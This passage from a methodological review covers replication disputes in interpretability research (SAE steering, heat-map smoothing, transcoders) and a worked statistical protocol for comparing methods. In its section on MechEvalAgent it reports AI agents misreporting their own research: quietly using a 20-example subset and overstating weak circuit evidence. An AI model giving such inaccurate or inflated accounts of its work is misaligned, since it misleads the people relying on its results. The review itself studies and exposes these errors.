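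On the nine-billion-parameter model, they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and reported a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE scores. But they also reran SAE steering without selection. Averaged over the two layers, the SAE score was 0.166 in AxBench, 0.340 in the rerun, and 0.508 after selection. About half of the gain was therefore present without selection, and at layer 31 the share was three quarters.

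Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher scores in the rerun. The two papers describe several differences:

- **Judge.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o mini.
- **Instructions.** AxBench drew them all from one collection, Alpaca-Eval. Arad and colleagues used three collections, depending on whether the concept concerned text, mathematics or code.
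- **Steering.** AxBench added the latent's direction to the activation. Arad and colleagues raised the latent's value inside the SAE and used the SAE's reconstruction.
- **Formula.** AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each output, then averages over outputs. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the outputs first, then took the harmonic mean.

The change of formula cannot lower scores, but it can raise them. Suppose one output expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's formula gives each output 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Steered models often trade concept against instruction in this way, so the change of formula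 may explain a good part of the increase, though nobody has measured how much.

This matters because Arad and colleagues copied the supervised methods' scores from AxBench instead of rescoring them. If ReFT-r1 had gained in the same proportion as the unselected SAEs, it would have scored about 0.97 at layer 20 and 1.11 at layer 31, far ahead of the selected SAEs. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that the claim that SAEs are competitive with supervised methods is unproven. Arad and colleagues also state that SAEs reached 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20, but they calculated that percentage relative to LoRA. The best such method is ReFT-r1, and relative to its score the figure is 86.7%.

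The average for selected SAEs covers only the concepts whose latents passed the selection threshold, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. In the paper's random sample of latents, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, and the AxBench comparison used a threshold ten times higher. A user who wants one of the excluded concepts would need another method.

The comparison between selected and unselected latents is more reliable because both went through the same evaluation. It supports the narrower claim that latents with high output scores steer better. But the table gives no intervals, and at layer 20 the score fell from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01, then rose to 0.546 at 0.1. This uneven pattern may mean that the last average was taken over few concepts.

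### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, then used the 50 best-matching pairs. They steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at layers 17 and 32, choosing the strength for each latent by cross-validation on 20 instructions. (They present the separate choice of strength as a departure from AxBench, which in fact also chose it separately for each concept.)

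The paper's title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the claim in the text is weaker. On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained behind prompting.

They also repeated AxBench's SAE and prompting tests on 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely matched the published ones. This is the closest thing to a direct replication in the dispute. It suggests that the higher unselected scores of Arad and colleagues came from their changes to the evaluation rather than from an error in AxBench.

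The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler labels can't be the whole explanation. SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept rating, the only one of the three that depends on the label, whereas it scored well below prompting with Neuronpedia's labels. Since prompting had the same simpler labels, this is good evidence that the new procedure finds latents whose effects match their labels, though it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA.

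Their statistics are better than those in the two earlier papers. They report bootstrap intervals, and they tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven forums, then tested it on layer 17 and four other forums. They found that the output score made only a modest difference once the labels were good. But they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs, so the result may be specific to Gemma.

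| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B (Llama 3.1 8B failed) |
| Latents | One per Neuronpedia concept | The same, filtered by output score | 50 best matches to Stack Exchange tags per forum |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini (the paper names both) |
| Baselines | Run in the study | Copied from AxBench | Prompting rerun, LoRA copied |
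| SAE training seeds | None, public SAEs | None, public SAEs | None, public SAEs |
| Intervals for steering scores | None | None | Bootstrap |

The reversal in this dispute therefore came mostly from changed methods. AxBench's result for latents with automatically written labels held up, and later work showed that other ways of choosing latents do better. How these better-chosen latents compare with supervised methods remains open, because none of the three studies scored prompting, LoRA and well-chosen latents on the same concepts with the same judge. Prompting was ahead in all three studies.

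### A reproduction from incomplete code

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies heat maps that show which parts of an image most influenced a classifier. An attacker can distort both the classification and the heat map by making tiny changes to the pixels. The paper proposes adding random noise to the image and then removing it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, before classification. It claims that this smoothing makes heat maps and classifications more robust.

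Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. For the heat maps, they attacked 4,276 images and measured how well each map picked out the object people had outlined. The table gives the share of pixels classified correctly and the overlap score, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The first five rows show existing methods for making heat maps.

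| Method | Pixels correct, original | Pixels correct, reproduction | Overlap, original | Overlap, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GradCAM | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Transformer Attribution with smoothing | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

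The main claim held. Smoothing improved Transformer Attribution on both measures, by slightly more than in the original. The classification results, from a random sample of 4,000 of the 50,000 images, also showed the same general trends.

The baseline scores and their ranking did not replicate. In the original, each method beats the one listed above it by exactly 0.02, until smoothing adds 0.03. Kurek and colleagues found the same even spacing in the original's results for two other classifiers and two other datasets, with two exceptions. Separate measurements would rarely be so regular, and the reproduction shows no such pattern. Some of the original's scores under attack were also higher than those *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) had reported without an attack. For GradCAM, the overlap was 0.58 under attack and 0.41 without.

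Kurek and colleagues could not establish the cause, but when they checked their own code without an attack, using the 2021 implementation, their scores closely matched those of Chefer and colleagues. They also found that a small difference in how two versions of the code implemented LRP changed its pixel accuracy from 51% to 67%, a difference four times as large as the improvement from smoothing.

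Other claims replicated less well. The original paper presents smoothing as an addition that works with any heat-map method. With a second classifier, DeiT, smoothing greatly improved Transformer Attribution but lowered the overlap for raw attention from 0.44 to 0.38 and didn't help rollout or LRP. The original paper also calls smoothing efficient, but it increased the running time of the heat-map test from about one hour to ten.

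Two theorems in the original paper could not be verified as stated. Kurek and colleagues supply corrected versions, but one of these also contains a mistake. Its proof requires the variance of the added noise to exceed two bounds, but the printed theorem says the variance must not exceed the larger one.

Most of the obstacles to the reproduction were practical. The only public code was one author's demonstration notebook, which lacked most of the experiments and used a different amount of noise from the paper. The authors told Kurek and colleagues that this code was out of date and that they would publish the newer version, but the team never received it. The team had to guess some settings, couldn't test two of the datasets, and ran everything with a single seed. The reproduction can confirm the direction of the main effect, but not whether the differences in baseline scores came from the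 code, the settings or something else.

### AI agents that rerun research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist on whether the work is coherent, reproducible and generalisable. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

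These percentages are weak evidence about published papers, because only ten of the 30 projects were repositories written by people. AI agents produced the other 20, ten as replications of known work and ten in answer to open questions.

A project could also fail because of a missing software package or repeated code, even if its results were right. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. Suppose a sound project has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of four checks in each run. If these errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of failing at least one check.

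One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and those of the full model, but a rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A third claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Among the human projects, one repository lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

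The most common inconsistency between claims and evidence was a missing test of statistical significance. Readers could see from the report that the test was missing, but they would have to inspect or run the code to find the 20-example subset.

Human experts, all co-authors on the paper, checked the same projects and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. Only one person reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. The agent is useful for finding specific errors, but the failure rate it reports depends heavily on the checklist and the rule for combining runs.

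### A claim that gained support

Paulo and colleagues claimed that transcoders are more interpretable than SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs. Their evidence came from autointerpretability tests judged by Llama 3.1 70B. On the smallest model, Pythia 160M, the skip transcoder scored 86.4% on fuzzing against 74.6% for the SAE, and 0.47 against 0.28 on simulation. They tested about 500 latents for fuzzing and 50 for simulation, and reported no results from additional training seeds.

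The advantage didn't extend to every metric. On sparse probing, skip transcoders did better at most layers of Pythia 160M, but SAEs did better at layers 10, 14 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption scores were too noisy to rank the methods. The SAEs on Gemma explained only 17% to 22% of the variance, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders. An SAE takes as input the same activation it has to reconstruct, so such low figures may mean the baseline was poorly trained.

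Korznikov and colleagues later compared transcoders and SAEs on their small language model with known neuron vectors, giving both methods the same dictionary size and sparsity as the layer. The transcoder had a higher cosine similarity with the true vectors (0.709 against 0.465) and about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the number of active latents from 8 to 4 or 16, and when they used BatchTopK or Matryoshka versions of both methods, with three seeds per setting.

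This result favors the same method as the 2025 claim and removes one objection to that claim, because the comparison no longer depends on a language model's descriptions of latents. Luck in training the SAE or transcoder is also unlikely to explain such a large gap, since the comparison used multiple seeds.

But it tests a different claim in a favourable setting. The score measures whether a method recovers known vectors, not whether people or judges can interpret its latents. All the comparisons use layer 2 of that one model, so the three seeds per setting don't show how the ranking would vary between base models. They also use plain transcoders, while most of the 2025 evidence is about skip transcoders.

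The test layer suits transcoders especially well. Like a transcoder, it multiplies its input by one matrix, keeps the eight largest results and multiplies those by a second matrix, so a transcoder could in principle copy it exactly. No sparse transcoder could do this in an ordinary model, where many neurons are active at once. The claim is better supported than in 2025, but the size of the advantage in ordinary models remains uncertain.

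### Outcomes and what they can't tell us

| Claim | Later test | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents with automatic labels steer worse than prompting (Wu and colleagues) | Rerun with 100 random latents | Held | Large gap, same kind of labels |
| SAEs are not competitive for steering (Wu and colleagues) | New ways of choosing and labelling latents | Partly reversed | Changed method |
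| Selected SAEs are competitive with supervised methods (Arad and colleagues) | No rescoring of the supervised methods | Unresolved | Changed evaluation, copied baselines |
| Smoothing makes heat maps more robust to attack | Reproduction by Kurek and colleagues | Direction held, baseline scores and ranking did not | Unknown; the team had only outdated, partial code |
| Smoothing helps any heat-map method | Six methods on a second classifier | Failed for three | Claim too broad |
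| An AI agent's circuit has a correlation of 0.66 with the full model | Rerun by MechEvalAgent | 0.72 | Undeclared subset of 20 examples |
| Transcoders beat SAEs (Paulo and colleagues) | Recovery of known vectors | Supported in one small model | Real advantage, in a test that suits transcoders |

Researchers tend to retest claims that are famous, surprising or suspicious, so the share of rows that failed to replicate is not a reliable estimate of how many interpretability claims are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 published comparisons are wrong, and other teams retest half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the sound ones. They would retest ten wrong comparisons and eight sound ones, and find a failure rate of 56% instead of 20%. The bias can also go the other way, because papers with complete, working code are the easiest to retest and may be more reliable than the rest.

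The rows aren't independent either. Three concern steering on the same Gemma models, and two come from the same paper on heat maps. Several outcomes also depend on how broadly the claim is worded.

Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate of how often published comparisons fail to replicate. If two of five randomly chosen claims failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 5% to 85%. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a complete list of published comparisons, a much larger random sample from it, and a definition of failure set before they rerun anything.

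## A protocol for comparing two methods, worked through with numbers

Most of the unresolved comparisons above remain so because researchers trained each method once, copied a rival's scores from another paper, or claimed more than they had tested. A team can avoid these problems by making its main decisions in order, before the final runs. The eight steps below follow a fictional team that has designed a new SAE architecture, A, and wants to show that it beats the best existing one, B.

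### 1. Write down the claim and the estimand

The claim "A trains better SAEs than B" doesn't specify the models or SAE settings, so the team defines the estimand more precisely. It is the difference between A's and B's average scores over training seeds, averaged with equal weights over open base models of up to three billion parameters. The SAEs have 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, and are trained on each model's middle layer. The team lists the eligible models and draws six at random, because six models chosen for convenience would support conclusions only about those six.

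*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions.

The team also decides what kind of claim to make. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical reform, argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the study design and the statistical method's guarantee all match. The review treats showing that a difference exists, estimating its size and showing that it is negligible as separate claims.

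### 2. Choose the comparators and the tuning budget

B is the strongest rival. The team adds a null comparator (an SAE with a random encoder) and a simple comparator (a probe on the model's raw neurons). It tunes A and B on models outside the six, trying ten settings for each with equal compute. Krishnamachari's minimum standard for a reproducible paper includes tuning baselines by the same procedure as the new method.

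Before training anything, the team scores a public SAE and compares the results with published scores. When Chanin did this for nine scores, eight agreed to within 0.012 and SCR top-500 was 0.042 lower. Chanin also found that a change in a widely used software library made every RAVEL run fail until the code was patched, which is a good reason to record software versions.

### 3. Name the primary metric and the smallest gain that matters

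The primary metric is sae-probes at k = 5. RAVEL would also test the decoder, but SAEBench's version has data only for Gemma 2 2B, so the team can't use it on all six models. The final claim will therefore cover how well latents detect concepts, but not how well they can be used to edit the model.

A takes longer to train than B, and the team decides it wouldn't switch to A for less than one extra correct classification in a hundred. The smallest gain that matters is therefore 0.010. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend setting this threshold at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Another team might reasonably choose 0.005.

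### 4. Pilot the noise

The team trains five SAEs with each method on a seventh model and finds a standard deviation between seeds of 0.0035, including scoring noise. Small pilots often underestimate this figure. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their training seed. They used pilots of five runs per method to plan equivalence tests that should have succeeded 80% of the time, but the tests succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time, and two-thirds of the pilots led to plans with too few runs.

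Their remedy is to plan with the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance. This raised the success rate to 78–80% but required about 1.5 times as many runs. For the fictional pilot, it raises the standard deviation used for planning from 0.0035 to 0.0046. With that value, five seeds per method give about an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.010 in one model. Knopov and Shvai also advise using at least five seeds per method, because their planning formula is unreliable with fewer.

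A pilot on one model may not represent the others. When Knopov and Shvai examined 25 copies of the language model BERT, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.002 on one language task and 0.061 on another. A second pilot on a different model would be a sensible precaution if the team has the resources.

### 5. Set the seeds and configurations

Training each of the two methods with five seeds on each of six models produces 60 SAEs. This would take about 180 GPU-hours if each SAE trained as fast as Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs. The final analysis excludes the pilot runs.

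The plan also has to state what a new seed changes. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools transfer between models. Each seed redrew the prompts that defined a tool, the data used to fit the map between models, and the random controls, except that their original run took the first prompts on the list instead of drawing them at random. In one task, that run's smallest samples contained only positive reviews, which produced a dip in the results that didn't appear with any other seed.

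A and B use random numbers differently, so the team plans an unpaired comparison. The correlations that Knopov and Shvai report between two methods' scores at the same seed range from −0.51 to 0.80, so pairing by seed doesn't reliably reduce noise.

### 6. Fix the analysis

The team files a dated public plan with these rules:

- Every model has equal weight in the average.
- For a claim about the six models, the standard error comes from variation between seeds. For a claim about the wider population, each model counts as one observation.
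- Each model also gets its own t-test, based on its own ten runs, with Holm's correction over the six tests.
- A failed training run stays in the analysis, and the paper reports how many runs failed.

The last rule matters because failures can be rare and serious. If one run in ten fails, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time, and an unreliable method will look as good as a reliable one.

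Some evidence from psychology suggests that fixing the plan in advance changes results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of articles that journals accepted before the results existed did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the plans.

### 7. Report absolute differences with intervals

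Because a p-value doesn't show the size of a difference, the team reports an interval for every comparison.

In the team's main runs, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.004. The difference between A and B on one model therefore has a standard error of 0.004 × √(2/5) = 0.0025 and a 95% interval of about ±0.006.

| Model | A − B | 95% interval | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
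| 1 | +0.018 | 0.012 to 0.024 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | A wins |
| 2 | +0.014 | 0.008 to 0.020 | 0.0006 | 0.010 | A wins |
| 3 | +0.011 | 0.005 to 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.0125 | A wins |
| 4 | +0.006 | 0.0002 to 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.025 | Undecided |
| 5 | +0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | 0.45 | Not tested | Undecided |
| 6 | −0.009 | −0.015 to −0.003 | 0.007 | 0.0167 | B wins |

Model 4 shows why the plan needs so much detail. If the team had estimated one standard deviation from all 60 runs, the test would have had 48 degrees of freedom instead of 8, and the p-value would have fallen from 0.045 to 0.022. That is below Holm's threshold, so A would have won on four models instead of three. Both analyses are defensible, so the team has to choose one before seeing the table.

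A's average lead over the six models is 0.007. The uncertainty around that number depends on what the team wants to conclude from it.

**These six models.** Only seed noise matters here. The standard error is 0.0025/√6 = 0.0010, and the 95% interval is 0.005 to 0.009.

The six differences have a standard deviation of 0.0097, so the standard error is 0.0097/√6 = 0.0040. With six observations, the multiplier is 2.57, and the interval for the mean difference in the population they came from is −0.003 to 0.017.

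For a new model from that population, the prediction interval is 0.007 ± 2.57 × 0.0097 × √(1 + 1/6), or −0.020 to 0.034. This is the range for the difference another team would measure with five seeds per method. Removing the seed noise narrows it only slightly, to −0.019 to 0.033.

Pairing A's and B's runs by seed number and treating the 30 differences as independent would be wrong for all three questions, though it gives a p-value of about 0.001. It counts real differences between models as noise when the question is about these six models, and it counts five seeds on one model as five separate models when the question is about the population or a new model.

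Running 20 seeds per method instead of five would hardly narrow the interval for the population, which would extend about 0.0099 on either side instead of 0.0102. The team would have done better to spread the same 60 runs over 15 models, with two seeds per method on each. If the leads varied by the same amount, the interval would then extend only 0.0056 on either side. This design would give much weaker evidence about any single model, so the best choice depends on the claim written down in step 1.

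### 8. Match the wording to the evidence

| Result | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| Six models: 0.005 to 0.009 | "Across these six models, A scored 0.007 higher than B on average, less than the 0.010 we had set as the smallest gain that matters." |
| Population: −0.003 to 0.017 | "We can't tell which method is better on average for open models of this size." |
| New model: −0.020 to 0.034 | "On another model of this kind, either method could lead by more than 0.010." |
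| Separate tests with Holm's correction | "A was better on three models and B on one, and two comparisons were undecided." |
| 30 seed pairs: p ≈ 0.001 | None |

The title "A beats B" would be misleading, even though A's lead across these six models is almost seven times its standard error. The whole interval for model 1 is above 0.010, which is a good reason to use A on that model, but someone who works with model 6 should keep B. The team can look for what makes model 6 different, but any explanation it finds is exploratory until someone tests it on new models.

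*PatchLens* (2026), a study of interpretability tools for non-experts, words its claims carefully. It reports intervals and the smallest effect its design could reliably detect, and it doesn't describe any result as showing "no difference" between the tools. Six of its nine learning objectives were each measured by a single question, so it reports accuracy on each objective without statistical tests.

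### Claiming equivalence or non-inferiority

Sometimes the useful claim is that a method is as good as one that takes more compute. Researchers can support that claim with an equivalence test, but not with a nonsignificant difference.

The test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher sets a margin in advance, here 0.010, and assumes that the methods differ by at least that much. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a lead of 0.010 or more for A and the other to rule out the same for B. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.010 and 0.010. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, matching the level of each test.

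This gives different results for the two undecided models. On model 5, the 90% interval is −0.003 to 0.007, so the methods are equivalent within the margin. The equivalence test's p-value is 0.007, which would pass even if the team had planned tests on all six models and divided the threshold by six. On model 4, the interval is 0.001 to 0.011, so the team can't claim equivalence. After Holm's correction, it can't claim a difference either.

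For two methods that really are equal, an equivalence test with 80% power needs roughly

n = 17 × (seed standard deviation / margin)²

runs per method, where 17 is 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)². With a standard deviation of 0.004 and a margin of 0.010, this gives fewer than three, so the minimum of five applies. Halving the margin raises the requirement to 11, or 12 after a correction for small samples.

Knopov and Shvai developed their method after one of their own equivalence tests failed. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The scores differed by 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but the test couldn't establish equivalence. They later calculated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of doing so. It would have needed about 12 runs per method if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.006. These figures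 are rough because two runs per method give a very poor estimate of the noise.

Two methods can also be equivalent on average but differ widely on individual models. The 90% interval for A's average lead across the six models is 0.005 to 0.009, which lies inside the margin. The team could therefore call A and B "equivalent on average", although A leads by 0.018 on one model and trails by 0.009 on another. The two methods in Knopov's experiment had nearly the same average across five test sets, but the new one was ahead by 0.028 on one set and behind by 0.012 on another. The team can claim equivalence on every model only if each one passes the equivalence test.

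*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) offers a precedent in interpretability. It tested whether linear probes and probes with a small neural network were equivalent, averaging over seeds within each of ten language models and treating each model as one observation. Its equivalence margin of 0.03 was twice a tolerance based on how little the scores varied across the best three layers. Basing the margin on that variation doesn't show whether a user would care about a difference of 0.03.

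Non-inferiority is the weaker claim that A is not worse than B by the margin or more. It needs only one of the two tests, so only the lower end of the interval matters. For the population of models, the 90% interval for A's average lead is −0.001 to 0.015. The team can't claim equivalence, because A might be ahead by more than 0.010, but it can claim that A is not worse than B by 0.010 or more on average. A could still be much worse on a particular new model, as the prediction interval shows.

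The choice of margin can decide the result. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the interval can declare almost any pair of methods equivalent. For this reason, medical regulators have long had separate guidance on choosing it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace the older guidance.

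### When retraining costs too much

Many teams can't afford 60 training runs, and a standard that only rich laboratories could meet would exclude useful work. This objection mainly concerns SAEs and transcoders, since probes and difference-in-means vectors take little compute to refit. It is a fair objection to the full design, but cutting every comparison to one or two seeds is a poor response. Knopov's four training runs had almost no chance of supporting the intended claim. A team with a small budget would do better to choose a question it can answer with the runs it can afford.

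One option is to use smaller base models and keep all the seeds. This still tests the training recipe across several models, but provides no direct evidence about large ones. That evidence can matter, because Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. As a check, the team could add one run of each method on a large model. If the seed standard deviation there were also 0.004, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 0.0057, so only a gap above about 0.011 would be informative.

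Another option is to keep the trained SAEs and repeat only the scoring, with new texts, prompts or judges. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend starting with new draws of example texts, which takes the fewest resources. Repeating the scoring can support a claim about the finished SAEs, but not about the methods used to train them. Knopov and Shvai simulated 95% intervals that accounted for variation in test items but not in training seeds. When seed noise was large, those intervals contained the true difference between the training methods only 53% of the time, regardless of how many runs were averaged.

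The team can also narrow the claim to one model. Five seeds of each method then require ten runs instead of 60, and give the same evidence about that model as the full design. The team can't claim anything about other models, and the title and abstract have to reflect this. If both methods share a long first stage of training, the team can run that stage once and repeat only the rest, but the result then applies only to that starting checkpoint.

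For a paper that introduces a new architecture, smaller models are usually the best choice, because no other option supports a claim about the recipe in more than one setting. Someone choosing between two public SAEs only needs to re-score them.

### Reporting checklist

"Evidence" below means that experiments or calculations show the item can change a conclusion. "Judgement" means that informed researchers could reasonably choose differently, so the paper has to give a reason for its choice.

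| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| The claim, the estimand and the population it covers | Judgement |
| How the configurations were chosen | Evidence that rankings vary between models; judgement about which models to include |
| A null comparator, a simple method and the strongest tuned rival | Evidence that stronger baselines shrink leads; judgement about which rival is strongest |
| Settings tried, their ranges and the compute used, for every method | Evidence that unequal tuning can create a lead |
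| The primary metric, and when the team chose it | Evidence against some metrics; judgement among the rest |
| The smallest gain that matters, or the equivalence margin | Judgement |
| The pilot's noise estimate and the planned number of runs | Evidence that small pilots recommend too few runs |
| Training seeds, what each one changes, and any failed runs | Evidence that the winner can change with the seed; judgement about the exact minimum |
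| A dated plan with the weights, tests, corrections and exclusions | Evidence from medicine and psychology, mostly observational |
| Both methods' scores and their difference, with an interval, in every configuration | Evidence that averages and percentages can mislead |
| Which population the interval around the average describes | Evidence that the interval can be several times wider for a broader claim |
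| For autointerpretability scores: corpus, sampling method, number of draws, explainer model and a measure of stability | Evidence that these choices can outweigh architecture |
| Code, software versions, hardware and the score of every run | Evidence that reruns can give different results |
| One sentence stating the strongest claim the intervals allow | Judgement, within the limits set by the intervals |
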